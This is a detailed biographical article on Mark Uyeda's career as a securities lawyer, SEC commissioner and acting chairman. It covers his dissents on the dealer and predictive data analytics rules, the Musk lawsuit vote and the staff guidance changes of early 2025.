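# Mark Uyeda: career as a securities lawyer, SEC commissioner and acting chairman

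## From law school to nomination, 1992–2022

Mark Toshiro Uyeda (born 1970) is an American securities lawyer and a Republican member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. He joined its staff in 2006 and stayed, sometimes on loan elsewhere, until he became a commissioner in June 2022. He was acting chairman from 20 January to 21 April 2025, when Paul Atkins, who as a commissioner had first brought him to the SEC, became chairman. In December 2026 Uyeda was one of only two commissioners in office.

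### How the SEC works

Congress created the SEC in 1934 to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help businesses raise money (capital formation). Up to five commissioners lead it. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, so a president has to nominate people from outside his own party to fill all five seats. This is how Joe Biden, a Democrat, came to nominate Uyeda.

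The president also chooses which commissioner will be chairman, and can designate a sitting commissioner as acting chairman until a permanent one takes office. Every commissioner, including the chairman, has one vote on rules and enforcement cases, but the chairman decides what comes up for a vote and directs the staff. A commissioner in the minority can argue, vote no and publish a dissent, but has very few people to help. Uyeda said a commissioner's own office had four staff and a confidential assistant.

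SEC staff first draft a rule. If a majority of commissioners votes to propose it, the SEC publishes it and invites public comment. The staff then revise the draft, and a second vote makes it final and binding. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking, requires this process, and a court can throw out a rule that lacks a rational basis. The SEC must also consider a rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation, and on small firms. Some of the thresholds for "small" are old. Uyeda told senators at the Senate Banking Committee hearing *Nominations of Michael S. Barr, Jaime E. Lizarraga, and Mark Toshiro Uyeda* (2022) that an asset manager counted as small if it managed $25 million or less, a limit he thought needed another look.

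A rule can still be overturned after the SEC's final vote. In written answers after that hearing, Uyeda recounted the history of a rule requiring oil, gas and mining companies to disclose what they pay to governments. Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC adopted a version in 2012, but a federal court vacated it. The SEC adopted another in 2016, and Congress struck it down in 2017 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a new rule and bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. The SEC adopted a third version in 2020, but the deadline for complying with it had still not arrived when Uyeda wrote in the spring of 2022.

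The career staff work under the commissioners and are civil servants who stay when administrations change. They draft rules, examine firms, investigate misconduct and publish their own interpretations of the law. For example, the staff issue accounting bulletins, which explain how they interpret accounting requirements, without a Commission vote. A smaller group of staff lawyers works directly for individual commissioners. Uyeda did both kinds of job and also spent long stretches on detail, a temporary assignment to another agency or to Congress.

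### Private practice and California

Uyeda earned a bachelor's degree in business administration from Georgetown University in 1992. He told Barone (2023), in *Trailblazing Georgetown alumnus joins SEC leadership*, that he had wanted to combine business with international relations. An internship on Capitol Hill with Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman from California, was probably the more consequential part of his time at Georgetown. He returned to Cox's office in his junior and senior years.

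He graduated with honors from Duke University's law school in 1995. He was notes editor of the *Duke Law Journal*, which in February of that year published his 52-page note on the president's constitutional power to send troops into small-scale conflicts.

From 1995 to 1996 he was an associate at Kirkpatrick & Lockhart (now K&L Gates) in Washington, and from 1997 to 2004 at O'Melveny & Myers in Los Angeles. Much of his work there was preparing prospectuses and annual reports. A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to investors who are being offered its securities. The annual report on Form 10-K updates much of that information and adds audited accounts. The lawyer gathers the facts from the company, works out with its managers and accountants which ones investors need, and checks the draft against the SEC's requirements. A false or missing statement can bring a lawsuit.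 Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, emphasized this experience in 2022, saying he had been told that no other sitting commissioner had it.

Uyeda testified that he had advised clients on, and helped to implement, five major securities statutes. The dates suggest that he advised clients on the three passed during his years at law firms: the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act (1995), the National Securities Markets Improvement Act (1996) and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002). They also suggest that he helped to implement the two passed while he was at the SEC, the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) and the JOBS Act (2012), which eased some of the rules for smaller companies raising money.

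In 2004 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger appointed Uyeda chief advisor to the California Corporations Commissioner, who headed the state's securities regulator. States work alongside the SEC, policing securities fraud and licensing many of the people who sell investments or advise on them. Uyeda has described the post briefly, saying that the office pursued an investor-protection agenda and worked with the SEC and other states. He also said that he would be one of the few state regulators ever to sit on the Commission. According to *President Biden Nominates Former DOC (AKA DBO & DFPI) Attorney To SEC*, a post on a California corporate law blog, several alumni of the department had gone to work at the SEC, but none that the writer knew of had become a commissioner.

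He also told the Senate that he had spent the vast majority of his career in public service, which slightly overstated the share. By 2022 he had spent about nine years in private practice and eighteen in government, or two-thirds of his career in public service.

### On the SEC staff, 2006–2022

Cox became chairman of the SEC in 2005. According to the McDonough School of Business' *Mark Uyeda (B’92) Brings Years of Experience and Connections as New SEC Commissioner*, he put Uyeda, his former intern, in touch with Atkins, then a Republican commissioner, and Atkins brought Uyeda to the agency as his counsel in 2006. A commissioner's counsel reads draft rules and proposed enforcement cases before the votes, briefs the commissioner and negotiates changes with the staff. The job offers an unusually good view of the whole agency because it covers everything the Commission votes on.

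He also worked in the Division of Investment Management, which oversees mutual funds, other investment companies and the advisers who manage them. He served there as senior special counsel and as assistant director, though his biographies don't give dates for either position. He won the SEC Chairman's Award for Excellence and the SEC Capital Markets Award. He told senators that he had helped set up the Asset Management Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advised the SEC on the fund industry.

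Uyeda next worked for Commissioner Michael Piwowar, an economist and fellow Georgetown alumnus, though official biographies differ on his title. The SEC's current biography, *Mark T. Uyeda*, lists him as counsel to both Piwowar and Atkins. An earlier version, SIFMA's *Mark T. Uyeda*, on the securities industry association's website, lists him as senior advisor to Acting Chairman Piwowar, as did Toomey's office in 2022. Both can be right, because Piwowar was an ordinary commissioner until January 2017, when President Donald Trump took office and made him acting chairman. He led the agency until Jay Clayton became chairman that May. Uyeda was probably counsel first and became senior advisor when Piwowar became acting chairman. Either way, he saw up close how a commissioner runs the SEC for a few months between permanent chairmen, which he would do himself eight years later.

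Under Clayton he was again a senior advisor to the chairman. The order of events in these years is hard to establish because he was also on detail to the Treasury Department in 2017 and 2018, as a policy advisor to its senior leadership. Quaadman (2022), in *220510 Mark Uyeda Nomination Senate Banking*, a letter of support from the US Chamber of Commerce, credited him with work there that informed reports on updating outdated parts of financial regulation. Quaadman did not name the reports or say which ideas were Uyeda's, so the letter is weak evidence for attributing any particular Treasury recommendation to him.

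In 2020 he had a similar advisory role at the Department of Labor, which regulates private pension plans. The SEC biography gives no further detail about that role. In January 2021 the SEC lent him to Toomey, and he worked as securities counsel on the Banking Committee's minority staff. He was still on loan in May 2022, when the committee held a hearing on his own nomination.

Apart from his time in the division, Uyeda had worked for two Republican commissioners, a chairman whom Trump appointed, two departments in Trump's administration and a Republican senator. The pattern is fairly plain, but it is weak evidence of his own views, because staff lawyers work for whoever holds the office.

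### The 2022 nomination

Biden announced the nominations of Uyeda and Jaime Lizárraga, an adviser to the Democratic House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, on 6 April 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Biden Nominates 2 New SEC Commissioners* (2022). Uyeda was to take the Republican seat that Elad Roisman had left earlier in the year. In *Testimony of Mark T. Uyeda*, Uyeda (2023) put the remainder of the term at twelve months when he appeared before the committee.

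Toomey welcomed the choice the same day. In his statement, the Senate Banking Committee's *Toomey Praises Nomination of Mark Uyeda for SEC Commissioner*, he mostly spoke warmly of Uyeda as a colleague, but ended by hoping that Uyeda would carry out the SEC's "narrow statutory mandates". The word "narrow" mattered because Toomey thought financial regulators, including the SEC, were straying into global warming and social justice. He made that complaint when he opened the confirmation hearing on 19 May, and wanted elected representatives to settle those questions.

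His case for Uyeda at the hearing rested on Uyeda's experience with prospectuses and 10-Ks, his nearly two decades as a state and federal regulator, and his awards. He also had letters of support from seven former SEC commissioners who had worked with Uyeda, three former heads of California's securities regulator whom Uyeda had advised, and several Asian American groups, including the National Asian Pacific American Bar Association and the Association of Asian American Investment Managers. Rafu Shimpo's *Mark Uyeda Nominated as SEC Commissioner* (2022) quoted a statement from another such group, the Japanese American Bar Association, on whose board Uyeda had once sat. He would be the first Asian Pacific American commissioner in the SEC's history. Piwowar, one of the seven former commissioners, later told the McDonough School of Business that Uyeda was probably among the most qualified people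 ever to join the Commission. Former bosses and associates can be expected to be kind, but seven is a large number of former commissioners to have worked with and left with a good opinion.

Uyeda testified that his grandfather's experience in business had helped shape his views on start-up financing and capital formation. His grandfather had to build his produce business in Southern California twice, the second time after the government had interned the family during the Second World War. He had trouble finding start-up money, in part because of racial discrimination.

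The questioning was gentle, and most of it went to Michael Barr, Biden's nominee for the Federal Reserve. Flook wrote in *SEC Nominees Lizarraga, Uyeda Cruise Through Banking Panel Hearing* that the two SEC nominees had "said little of substance". Senator Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether they would bring the Asset Management Advisory Committee's recommendations on diversity in the fund industry to a vote. Uyeda replied that he would consider any item that Gary Gensler, the chairman, put on the agenda. Menendez said he wanted a yes or a no, and sent the question again in writing. Uyeda then answered that yes, he would support a vote.

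He was more forthcoming with Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, who asked about Staff Accounting Bulletin 121. In that bulletin, then only weeks old, the SEC staff had told companies that hold crypto assets for customers to record a liability for them on their balance sheets. Lummis feared that this would leave customers worse off if the company failed. Uyeda said he had not studied the details, but he objected to the procedure. The commissioners had never voted on the bulletin. He suggested that if it worked as a rule in practice, there was a question whether it should have gone through public notice and comment, and whether Congress would get a chance to review it.

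His written answers after the hearing are a better guide to his thinking, although White House, SEC and congressional staff reviewed them before he submitted them. He declined to commit himself on pending proposals because a commissioner who has prejudged a rule invites a legal challenge, which is a proper reason but also a convenient one for a nominee.

Several questions were about crypto. The SEC has authority over a crypto asset only if it is a security. The usual test, from the Supreme Court's 1946 *Howey* decision, is whether people have put money into a common enterprise expecting profit from the efforts of others. Uyeda wrote that the conventional view was that bitcoin fails this test and is a commodity, and that if so, crypto assets factually indistinguishable from it would be commodities too. He would not endorse that view because the Commission might one day vote on it. He did say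 that the test is hard to apply, that legislation could help, and that investors might be better protected if the SEC decided earlier that an asset was a security, an argument that could support more regulation as easily as less. He took a clearer position on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. A presidential working group had recommended that only insured banks should issue them. Uyeda was skeptical, saying that an issuer that neither takes deposits nor makes loans is not much like a bank, and that the requirement could stifle innovation.

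Uyeda's main test for corporate disclosure was materiality. He used Justice Thurgood Marshall's definition, under which an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. He also cited Marshall's warning against burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". When Sherrod Brown, the committee's Democratic chairman, asked why investors should not have fuller information about climate risk, Uyeda agreed that they can benefit from more complete and more comparable disclosure but said the SEC also had to weigh the costs. He did not say how he would vote on the climate proposal then before the Commission, though his answers gave some indication.

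Brown also asked about "gamification", the use of game-like features and prompts in trading apps. Uyeda wanted to read the comments on a 2021 SEC request for information before giving a view. He listed steps the agency could take, including several that were not new rules, such as guidance, tests of how investors behave and investor education. The SEC returned to the subject in its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics.

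In his sharpest answer, on how to improve compliance at firms that are fined repeatedly, Uyeda wrote that the SEC should bring more cases against the individuals responsible. In his experience, after fifteen years at the agency, it often penalized the firm and left the executives alone. Its settlements referred to people as "Executive No. 1" or "Trader No. 1", and they could quietly move to another firm that knew little of what had happened. The answer suggests that he did not simply want the SEC to do less.

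The Senate Banking Committee sent the SEC nominations of Uyeda and Lizarraga to the full Senate by voice vote on 8 June 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Nominees Lizarraga, Uyeda Backed by Senate Banking Committee* (2022). The Senate confirmed both men by voice vote on 16 June, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC returns to full strength, not yet full speed* (2022). They joined Gensler, Caroline Crenshaw and Hester Peirce, returning the Commission to five members, three of them Democrats.

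## Commissioner in the minority, June 2022 to January 2025

Uyeda took the oath on 30 June 2022 (SEC, 2022). Gensler did not need either Republican's vote as long as Crenshaw and Lizárraga voted with him, so Uyeda's dissents seldom changed a result. But judges and the industry groups that sue the SEC read dissents closely. In February 2024 he wrote a dissent that anticipated much of the reasoning in a court decision nine months later.

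His first term, the remainder of Roisman's, ended on 5 June 2023, according to The DI Wire's *Mark Uyeda Sworn in as SEC Commissioner*. Biden nominated him again that month for a term ending in 2028, and the Senate confirmed him on 20 December. He kept voting in the meantime because the law lets commissioners stay for a limited time after their terms expire. He took his second oath on 28 December 2023, and the SEC (2024) announced it on 3 January.

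A trade-press profile, Global Trading's *Trump's acting SEC chair has history of opposing fellow commissioners*, described his record of voting against enforcement, data collection and ESG (environmental, social and governance) measures. It said he was often the only commissioner opposed, so Peirce, the other Republican, often voted the other way. He also opposed the SEC's climate disclosure rule and its approach to crypto enforcement, and was able to act on both as acting chairman in 2025.

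In his dissents, Uyeda repeatedly argued that the SEC was using power Congress had not given it, had not weighed the costs properly, had not shown the public what it was really going to adopt, and was making policy by suing people. Most of these objections appear in his dissent on who counts as a securities dealer.

### The dealer rule

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires dealers to register with the SEC. A dealer is a person or firm in the business of buying and selling securities for its own account. The Act excludes anyone who does so "not as a part of a regular business", usually called a trader. A trading firm that counts as a dealer must hold a minimum amount of capital, report to regulators, keep records and join a self-regulatory body such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Acting as a dealer without registering is a felony.

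On 6 February 2024 the SEC voted 3–2 to adopt new tests for who counts as a dealer. The tests, as summarized in *SEC Withdraws Appeal of Court Decision to Vacate Its Dealer Rules* (Wink, Culhaci and Behar, 2025), applied to anyone with at least $50 million in assets. A firm would be a dealer if it regularly offered both to buy and to sell the same security at or near the best prices. It would also be a dealer if it earned its revenue mainly from the gap between buying and selling prices, or from the incentives that trading venues offer for such orders. The main targets were principal trading firms, which trade their own money, often at high speed, and have no customers. The tests could also cover hedge funds and crypto traders.

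In *Statement on Final Rules Regarding the Further Definition of a Dealer-Trader*, Gensler (2024) argued that firms acting as dealers should follow the rules for dealers. He recalled Drysdale Government Securities, an unregistered firm that collapsed in 1982 with $30 million in capital and a portfolio of perhaps $4 billion. After a run of such failures, Congress extended regulation to dealers in Treasury securities in 1986. By 2019, principal trading firms accounted for about 60 percent of the volume on the platforms where Treasury dealers trade with one another, and some had never registered. Gensler also said the majority had responded to comments by dropping a numerical test for Treasury trading and a test based on how closely a firm's purchases and sales matched during the day.

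Uyeda (2024) replied in *Statement on Further Definition of "As a Part of a Regular Business"* that the SEC had no authority to do this. He wrote that dealers had historically had customers, and that the Act defines them alongside brokers, who trade on a customer's behalf. Anyone in a market can provide liquidity, which makes it easier for others to trade, so providing it could not distinguish a dealer from a trader. He also objected that a firm outside the new tests might still be a dealer under older precedents, so a firm could comply with the rule and still not know whether it was a dealer.

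He devoted more of the dissent to economics. He argued that minimum capital exists so that a failing dealer can pay its customers, and that a firm without customers has nobody to protect this way. He also argued that higher costs would drive some firms out of the Treasury market at a bad time, because public debt had grown from $23.2 trillion to $34.1 trillion in four years while the balance sheets of the large dealers that trade directly with the Federal Reserve had stayed flat. The majority worried that unregistered firms would stop trading in a crisis, as many had in March 2020, but Uyeda pointed out that these firms had traded more during the stress of March 2023.

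Uyeda's point about customers was weaker than he made it sound. Drysdale's default hurt the firms that had lent it securities, and newspapers at the time reported that it threatened the solvency of several of them. Uyeda said it was telling that the majority had to go back forty years for an example. That was a fair point about how rarely this happens, but it didn't address the risk to trading partners. He and Gensler also measured the market differently. Gensler's 60 percent was a share of trading on the interdealer platforms, while Uyeda's 19 percent was the share of the whole Treasury market made up by firms not registered as dealers.

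The SEC had adopted several other rules for private funds since proposing this one, and he said it had never added up their combined costs and benefits. He called the series a "war on private funds". One of those rules, on private fund advisers, was already being challenged in court, and the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck it down that June in *NA of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* (2024).

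In the dissent, Uyeda also argued against making policy through enforcement. In January 2024 the SEC had settled with Aryeh Goldstein, who lent money to public companies and could convert unpaid debt into discounted shares after six to twelve months. The SEC treated him as an unregistered dealer. According to Uyeda, Goldstein had no customers and did not advertise, and since 2008 the SEC's website had suggested that people who buy and sell for themselves are not dealers. Uyeda thought that an agency with a new view of an old practice should explain that view in a rule or guidance and take public comment. The SEC maintained that the Act had always covered such people. In a similar case it argued that the defendant had offices, employees and accounting records, and that its business model was to buy and sell securities.

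On 21 November 2024 federal judge Reed O'Connor threw out the dealer rule in two parallel cases, one brought by private fund groups and the other by crypto groups. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2024) held that the SEC had exceeded its authority because Congress in 1934 had understood a dealer to be someone with customers. It relied in part on two treatises from the 1930s that Uyeda had cited, though the dissent it quoted with approval was Peirce's. O'Connor was also troubled that the definition was so broad that the SEC had to exempt the Federal Reserve. Because he decided the case on the SEC's authority, he did not rule on whether its analysis was arbitrary or consider Uyeda's economic arguments.

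The legal question is less settled than the Texas result suggests. *SEC's Dealer Rule Vacated*, a note from the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, also cited two 2024 cases, *Almagarby* and *Keener*. In both, the federal appeals court in Atlanta accepted the SEC's view that people in much the same business as Goldstein were dealers. Uyeda had listed the two cases among the enforcement cases that troubled him.

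The SEC appealed the Texas rulings on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration changed. It dropped the appeals on 20 February, when Uyeda was acting chairman, so no appeals court reviewed the rule. The SEC's *Unopposed Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2025) names him, because of his office, as one of the parties defending the rule, which he had voted against.

### The predictive data analytics proposal

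The SEC had been looking at trading apps since early 2021, when small investors rushed to buy GameStop shares. Its request for information in August 2021 drew more than 2,300 comments. A law clinic at Pace University wrote that live price alerts lead people to check their portfolios and trade more than long-term savers should. The trading app Robinhood replied that conflicts of interest are nothing new and that investors can deal with them if firms disclose them.

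Uyeda and Peirce voted against a rule that the SEC proposed on 26 July 2023, while Gensler, Crenshaw and Lizárraga voted for it (Jim Hamilton's blog, 2023). The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) covered all broker-dealers, the firms that trade for customers or for themselves, and all investment advisers required to register with the agency. It applied when they used a "covered technology" with investors, meaning any algorithm, model, calculation or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes".

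The definition covered machine learning and large language models, but also much simpler tools. A spreadsheet that used past market returns to work out the best mix of assets for a client and off-the-shelf software that drafted advertisements for a firm's services would both count. A web page showing an account balance or a chatbot that reset passwords would not.

A firm would have to examine each actual or reasonably foreseeable use of such technology for conflicts of interest. If a conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have to eliminate it or neutralize its effect. It would also need written procedures, an annual review and records for SEC examiners.

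A trading app might earn money whenever a customer trades and use software that learns which notifications get which customers to trade. The firm would first check whether the software takes the firm's revenue into account, either because an engineer designed it to or because it learned to. The firm would then check whether the notifications put its own interest first. It could send them to one group of customers and not to a similar group, and compare how often each group trades, what the trading costs and how the investments do. If the notifications produced more revenue and worse results for customers, telling customers that the firm profits when they trade would not be enough. The firm could switch the notifications off, take revenue out of the software's objective, or keep the notifications and neutralize the effect, for example by changing how the software weighs data that favors the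 firm, as DarrowEverett's *Danger, Does Not Compute* explained.

This last point was the biggest change, since US securities law relies heavily on disclosure. The majority reasoned that a description of a complex model that keeps learning would be long, technical and soon out of date, and few investors would understand it. Software can also spread a conflict to all of a firm's customers much faster than a human broker could. The proposal cited a 2022 settlement with Charles Schwab over automated portfolios advertised as having no advisory fee. The SEC alleged that Schwab had set the portfolios' cash holdings at levels that guaranteed revenue for an affiliate, without telling clients about the conflict.

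In *Statement on the Proposals re*, Uyeda (2023) called the SEC's proposal "breathtakingly broad". He said it might reach a simple calculator, a spreadsheet, an application that projects retirement savings, or even an abacus, and that firms would spend countless hours documenting why such tools posed no conflict. He predicted that some firms would avoid automation altogether, leaving investors worse off. The spreadsheet example was fair because the SEC's own text included it. The abacus was mostly a joke, since a tool that only adds up a balance does not predict or guide anything, but the retirement application probably would have been covered.

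The majority had chosen a broad definition so that the rule would still work as technology changed. Two months earlier, Uyeda had warned in a speech that "today's specific proposal will be tomorrow's outdated rule". This proposal was general enough to avoid that problem, but he objected that it covered nearly everything.

He also thought the rule unnecessary. In 2019 the SEC had adopted Regulation Best Interest, which governs brokers' recommendations to retail customers, and had published guidance on advisers' duty to put clients first. The majority answered that the new duties would complement these, and that a firm that met the new duties might in some respects satisfy its existing obligations as well. But Regulation Best Interest left a gap because it applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. Robinhood had told the SEC that the regulation did not apply to its model, in which customers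 choose their own trades. Uyeda wrote that if the SEC was worried about interactions of this kind, it should have narrowed the proposal to them. The SEC had listed nearly the same option among the alternatives it considered. A narrower rule would still have covered the trading app described above. However, Uyeda called the gap "perceived" and did not promise to vote for a narrower rule.

His last objection was to a pattern in which the SEC put something "somewhat outlandish" in a proposal, commenters spent their effort attacking it, and the final rule took a different approach that the public had not seen in full. He pointed to the money market fund rules adopted two weeks earlier, which he had also opposed. The SEC had proposed making funds adjust their share price when many investors left at once, but adopted a mandatory withdrawal fee instead. The law allows a final rule to differ from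 the proposal if it is a "logical outgrowth" of it. Uyeda did not think a passing mention in the proposal met that standard. He did not complain about the length of the comment period for this proposal, which ran until 10 October, two months after it appeared in the *Federal Register*.

Peirce (2023) was harsher in *Through the Looking Glass*, accusing the majority of hostility to technology and of losing faith in informed investors' ability to think for themselves. In his statement, Uyeda wrote less about the majority's attitude and more about the text of the rule.

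Consumer groups praised the rule, and industry criticized it. InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* reported the argument that the rule would push firms away from brokerage, where most small investors get their advice, and toward advisory accounts. The fund industry's trade association, the Investment Company Institute, was milder at first. On the day of the vote, ICI (2023) welcomed the SEC's interest in new technology but warned against reducing investors' choice of products and professionals.

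The SEC never held a final vote on the proposal. On 12 June 2025, with Atkins as chairman, it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*). The SEC's notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future rule on the subject will need a new proposal. The withdrawal is weak evidence of whether Uyeda was right, because the majority had changed and no court had considered the proposal.

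In his 2023 dissent, Uyeda objected that the proposal dealt with conflicts of interest, which the SEC had already covered, and that it applied to a great deal of technology unrelated to AI. He did not set out a general view of AI's risks. He said that AI could process large amounts of information efficiently and make investment advice cheaper, but that it had a "potential dark side" because it might harm the integrity of markets. He did not develop either point, and returned to the subject in later speeches.

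### The vote on suing Elon Musk

Musk began buying Twitter shares early in 2022. Under the rules at the time, an investor who acquired more than 5 percent of a public company's shares had ten days to disclose it. The SEC alleged that Musk disclosed his stake 11 days late and saved about $150 million by buying more shares before the news raised the price. It sued him on 14 January 2025, six days before the inauguration of Trump, whose campaign Musk had helped to fund.

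The SEC usually keeps commissioners' votes on a lawsuit confidential until the case is over. But Reuters' *Exclusive-Interim SEC chief cast sole vote against suing Musk* (2025) reported on 24 March that Uyeda had been the only one of the five commissioners to vote against suing Musk. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Acting SEC Head Cast the Only Vote Against Suing Musk*, summarizing the report, added that Peirce had voted yes with the three Democrats and that the sources were anonymous. The evidence for the vote is therefore Reuters' reporting rather than a published SEC record.

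An earlier story makes it more believable. Bloomberg's *SEC Official Sought Staff's No-Politics Pledge on Musk Lawsuit* (2025) reported in February, also citing unnamed sources, that before the vote Uyeda's office had asked the enforcement staff to declare that politics had not motivated the case. The staff refused, and several officials complained to the SEC's inspector general. Adam Pritchard, a securities law professor at the University of Michigan who once worked in the SEC's general counsel's office, said the request came close to questioning the staff's integrity.

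Uyeda's suspicion had some basis. The investigation had run for nearly three years and reached the commissioners just before the change of administration. One person familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the timing looked bad and that the staff had debated waiting. The investigators answered that holding the case back would also have been a political decision. They had a fairly simple case about a missed deadline, and Musk had caused some of the delay by resisting a second round of testimony and failing to appear for a deposition in September 2024.

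An SEC spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg on Uyeda's behalf. The request suggests that he doubted the staff's motives, but it does not prove that he voted no for that reason. His vote is slightly at odds with his statement to senators in 2022 that the SEC should pursue more individuals, although he was then talking about executives at firms that repeatedly broke the rules.

The lawsuit continued after Trump took office. In May 2026 the SEC added Musk's revocable trust as a defendant and filed a proposed final judgment against it, according to the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026).

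## Acting chairman, January to April 2025

Trump made Uyeda acting chairman on 20 January 2025, and the SEC (2025) announced it the next day. Gensler had stepped down and Lizárraga had left, so three commissioners remained: Uyeda, Peirce and Crenshaw, the only Democrat. Uyeda needed one of the other two to win a vote, and he and Peirce could outvote Crenshaw whenever they agreed.

An acting chairman has the same powers as a permanent one. Most of them come from a 1950 reorganization plan, which gave the chairman control over hiring and supervising staff, dividing up their work and spending the agency's money. A later provision, *15 USC 78d2*, lets him choose which staff exercise powers that the Commission has delegated. The Commission must still vote to adopt or repeal a rule, or to file or drop a lawsuit. Without a vote, he can tell the SEC's lawyers to ask a court for more time, and the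 staff he supervises can publish guidance.

On 18 March, before the Senate had held Atkins's confirmation hearing, Bloomberg Law's *Acting SEC Head Remakes Agency Before Trump Pick Confirmed* (2025) described sweeping changes at the SEC under Uyeda.

### The Crypto Task Force

Uyeda launched the Crypto Task Force on 21 January. He could do this alone because it only involved giving staff a new assignment. Peirce led the task force, and two of Uyeda's advisers, Richard Gabbert and Taylor Asher, became its chief of staff and chief policy adviser. In its announcement, the SEC (2025) told it to draw clearer lines around what the agency regulates, find realistic ways for crypto businesses to register and design suitable disclosures. The SEC also criticized its own record, saying it had regulated crypto mainly by suing people, often on untested legal theories, and had left businesses unsure who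 had to register. Uyeda had made much the same complaint about the unregistered dealer cases.

The task force could consult and advise but not change rules. Its first practical use was in court. The SEC cited the task force's pending work as its reason for dropping its lawsuit against the crypto exchange Coinbase on 27 February, according to Patterson Belknap's *The First Two Months of the SEC Under President Trump* (2025). The same day, SEC staff published a non-binding statement that transactions in "meme coins", tokens that people buy largely for amusement or speculation, fall outside the securities laws. Trump had begun promoting his own meme coin in January.

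### Staff guidance

On 23 January SEC staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin 122, mainly to withdraw Bulletin 121, the 2022 guidance on safeguarding crypto that Lummis had asked Uyeda about at his confirmation hearing.

Deloitte's *C.2 Overview* explains that Bulletin 121 called for a matching asset as well as the liability for customers' crypto, both at market value. For example, a bank might safeguard $1 billion of customers' crypto, have $10 billion of its own assets and owe $9 billion to depositors and lenders, leaving $1 billion of equity, which belongs to shareholders.

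| | Under Bulletin 121 | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own assets | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Asset for customers' crypto | $1 billion | none |
| **Total assets** | **$11 billion** | **$10 billion** |
| Deposits and borrowing | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Liability for customers' crypto | $1 billion | none |
| Equity | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Equity as a share of total assets | 9.1 percent | 10 percent |

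Bulletin 121 made a bank look more heavily indebted without changing how much its shareholders owned. Bank regulators require a minimum amount of capital for a balance sheet of a given size, so safeguarding crypto used up capacity that the bank could have used for lending. By contrast, shares and bonds that a bank holds for customers normally stay off its balance sheet.

After the withdrawal, the bank follows the ordinary accounting standard for possible losses, which requires a liability only if a loss is probable and the bank can reasonably estimate the amount. If hackers stole 1 percent of the $1 billion in crypto and the bank had to compensate its customers, it would record a $10 million liability and a $10 million loss. Under Bulletin 121, by the method in BDO's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 121*, it would have cut the asset to $990 million, left the liability at $1 billion and reported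 the same loss. The two treatments differ mainly when no loss is expected, because Bulletin 121 still required the bank to record the asset and the liability.

Bulletin 121 did let investors see how much crypto a company was responsible for, in a business with a long history of thefts. The new bulletin (Federal Register, 2025) reminds companies that they must still explain these obligations and their risks, but they no longer have to report the amount on the balance sheet. The change was smaller for some banks. A September 2024 staff statement (republished by Publicnow, 2024) described a bank arrangement that the staff had already allowed to stay outside Bulletin 121.

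In 2022 Uyeda had objected that the commissioners never voted on Bulletin 121. They didn't vote on withdrawing it either, but that is hard to criticize because staff who can issue a bulletin can presumably withdraw it. His objection is harder to reconcile with other guidance that the staff published while he was acting chairman.

On 11 February, SEC staff changed their guidance on how large shareholders report their stakes. An investor with more than 5 percent of a company normally files a detailed form, Schedule 13D, but one that is not trying to influence control can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G. Previously, an investor could generally talk to management about executive pay or environmental and social issues and still use the short form. Under the new guidance, an investor that presses management to adopt a specific policy on these subjects may no longer be able to use it, according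 to Breheny, Fox and Gerber in *SEC Leadership Change Results in Key Policy Developments*. The change put a new constraint on fund managers without public comment. The standard Uyeda had suggested to Lummis raised at least the question of whether it should have gone through rulemaking.

The next day the SEC staff replaced their 2021 guidance on shareholder proposals, the resolutions that investors ask a company to put to a vote at its annual meeting. The new guidance let companies exclude proposals more easily. Many companies were already preparing for that year's meetings, and Breheny and colleagues advised them to consider whether to revise requests they had sent to the SEC.

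In a letter of 12 March, SEC staff made it easier for companies to raise money through advertised private offerings. Companies may sell these offerings only to accredited investors, who broadly must meet tests of wealth, income or financial knowledge, and must take reasonable steps to check that the investors qualify. The staff now accepted that a high minimum investment, such as $200,000, together with the investor's own confirmation could be enough. Uyeda had told senators about his grandfather's trouble finding start-up money, and this was one of the few early changes aimed directly at that kind of problem.

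### Formal orders of investigation

SEC investigators can ask anyone for documents and can require certain records from registered firms such as brokers. To compel evidence from others, they need a subpoena, which they can issue only after obtaining a formal order of investigation.

Until 2009 only the commissioners could issue these orders. In August that year, after the SEC had failed to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud, the Commission delegated the power to its enforcement director for one year, and in 2010 it extended the arrangement indefinitely. The director then shared the power with senior enforcement officers.

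The Commission took the power back on 10 March 2025. Uyeda and Peirce voted for the change and Crenshaw voted against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Take it to the Top*. The rule took effect four days later without public comment, which the law does not require for rules about an agency's internal organization. In the SEC's *Delegation of Authority to Director of the Division of Enforcement* (2025), the majority cited its experience with investigations and its wish to match resources to its priorities, but gave no example of an investigation that should not have happened.

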